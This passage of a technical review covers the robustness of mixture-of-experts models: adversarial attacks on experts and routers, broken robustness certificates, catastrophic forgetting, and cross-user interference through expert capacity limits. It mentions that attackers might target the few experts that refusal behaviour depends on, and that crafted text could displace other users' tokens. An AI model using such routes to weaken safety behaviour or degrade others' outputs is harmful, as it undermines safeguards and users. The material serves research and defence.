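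The experts are probably a greater weakness in these classifiers than near-ties in the routing. When Chen and colleagues trained only the routers to withstand attacks, about 76% of attacks failed to change the route, but more than half of those still produced a wrong answer. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that the experts are far more vulnerable than the router, and that attacks aimed at them cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 4%.

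A network can be sensitive to changes in its parameters as well as its inputs. In Rokah and colleagues' size-matched classifiers, larger shifts in the parameters raised the error faster in the mixtures than in the dense model. They attribute this to inputs switching experts, but one of the mixtures used soft selection, which blends the experts' outputs and never switches, so changes in the blend must also contribute.

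*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined robustness certificates for language models. A certificate is a claim that changing up to a given number of words in a text will not alter the model's answer. A common way to produce one is to mask random words in many copies of the text and take a majority vote of the model's answers. In two mixture-of-experts models, changing the input sent over half the tokens to a different set of experts. On SST-2, standard attacks found counterexamples to more than 30% of the certificates.

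Wang and colleagues' own method certifies that the routes stay within a larger pool of experts, then certifies the smaller network containing only this pool. In their tests it cut the share of broken certificates from more than 30% to zero in some cases, for about twice the running time. Their claim that routing caused the failures is not fully convincing, because the proof behind random masking, in its strict form, covers any classifier, however abruptly its output changes. Approximations in the older methods may also have contributed.

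Attackers may also be able to target particular experts, since some studies find that safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, depends heavily on a few of them.

### Keeping old skills

A network that trains on new data often loses skills it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is the same interference as between the French and German sentences at the start of this report, except that the network trains on the German sentences after the French ones, which can overwrite what it learned from the French.

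To see what separate modules can do, suppose a network first learns y = 2x and then trains only on y = −x. It has two modules that both start the second stage with a slope of 2, and a router that has already learned to tell the lines apart. The last column gives the squared error on y = 2x at x = 1 once the network fits y = −x exactly.

| Network | Slopes after the new line | Error on the old line |
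| --- | --- | --- |
| One module | −1 | 9 |
| Two modules, hard selection | 2 and −1 | 0 |
| Two modules, soft selection with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.63 and −1.29 | 0.43 |
| Two modules, but the router sends both lines to the first | −1 and 2 | 9 |

Hard selection protects the old module completely because that module never runs on the new data. Soft selection still gives the old module a tenth of the weight on every new example, so the module drifts. Neither method protects the old module if the router selects it for the new data.

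The protection here comes from separate storage, which requires extra parameters. If the total size is fixed, each module has less capacity, and a long series of tasks can use up all the free weights, as it did in Csordás and colleagues' experiments.

Dividing a network into modules does not guarantee that training will use them to preserve old skills. Sandbrink and colleagues trained two networks of the same size with the same modules, but only the one with fast, penalised weights on its modules kept its old skills. The difference therefore came from the training method.

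*PathNet* protects the first task by freezing its modules. Freezing a whole dense network and training a second one for the new task would also protect the first task, but modules let the new task reuse frozen parts.

In a large language model, most of these protections are incomplete. Every token goes through the same attention layers, which keep changing during further training, and the routers take those layers' output as input. An expert can therefore stay unchanged and still start receiving different tokens. Chen and colleagues observed a related effect in their image classifiers. After they trained the routers to withstand attacks, they trained the rest of the network the same way. Overall robustness improved, but attacks changed the routes more often than before.

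These experiments are small, and they do not compare forgetting in a large mixture of experts with forgetting in a dense model of the same size. They support only the claim that separate modules prevent forgetting when the router keeps old and new data apart and the shared parts of the network stay stable.

### Other people's inputs

Language model services usually process texts from many users together in a batch. In a dense transformer, the feed-forward block processes each token separately, so other users' texts don't affect its output, apart from tiny rounding effects. In a mixture of experts, they can affect it if each expert has a capacity limit and drops the tokens that exceed it.

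Suppose a user's token has the toy layer's scores, and the layer uses top-2 routing. The layer normally outputs 3.19. If tokens from other users have already filled expert 1, only expert 2 runs, and the layer outputs 0.269 × 1 ≈ 0.27. If expert 2 is full as well, the token's representation passes through the layer unchanged. The user could therefore send the same prompt twice and get different answers, depending on who else was using the service.

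The order in which the program fills the experts determines which users are affected. If it goes through the batch from first to last, the users at the end are affected. If it gives priority to tokens with the highest routing weights, a text full of tokens that strongly favour one expert can displace other users' tokens anywhere in the batch. Someone could in principle write such a text on purpose.

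In expert choice routing, tokens compete by design because each expert picks which tokens to process. This lets later words in a text affect how earlier ones are routed. Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to group tokens from different texts, but this makes each user's output depend on other users' texts.

Among these studies, Puigcerver and colleagues came closest to testing whether one user's input can harm another's. They attacked the load balance of their image model by altering images to raise the balancing loss as well as the prediction error, which could overload some experts and make them ignore tokens. The attack did no significant extra damage. But they altered the same images that the model was classifying, so the test does not show whether an attack can harm other users' inputs.

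Modularity and sparsity do not cause this dependence by themselves. Top-k routing without a capacity limit chooses each token's experts from that token's own scores, and soft selection methods such as SMEAR compute their blend from a single text. Adding experts would not remove the dependence if the router kept sending most tokens to the same few. A service can avoid it by removing the capacity limit, but the load across its processors would then be less even.
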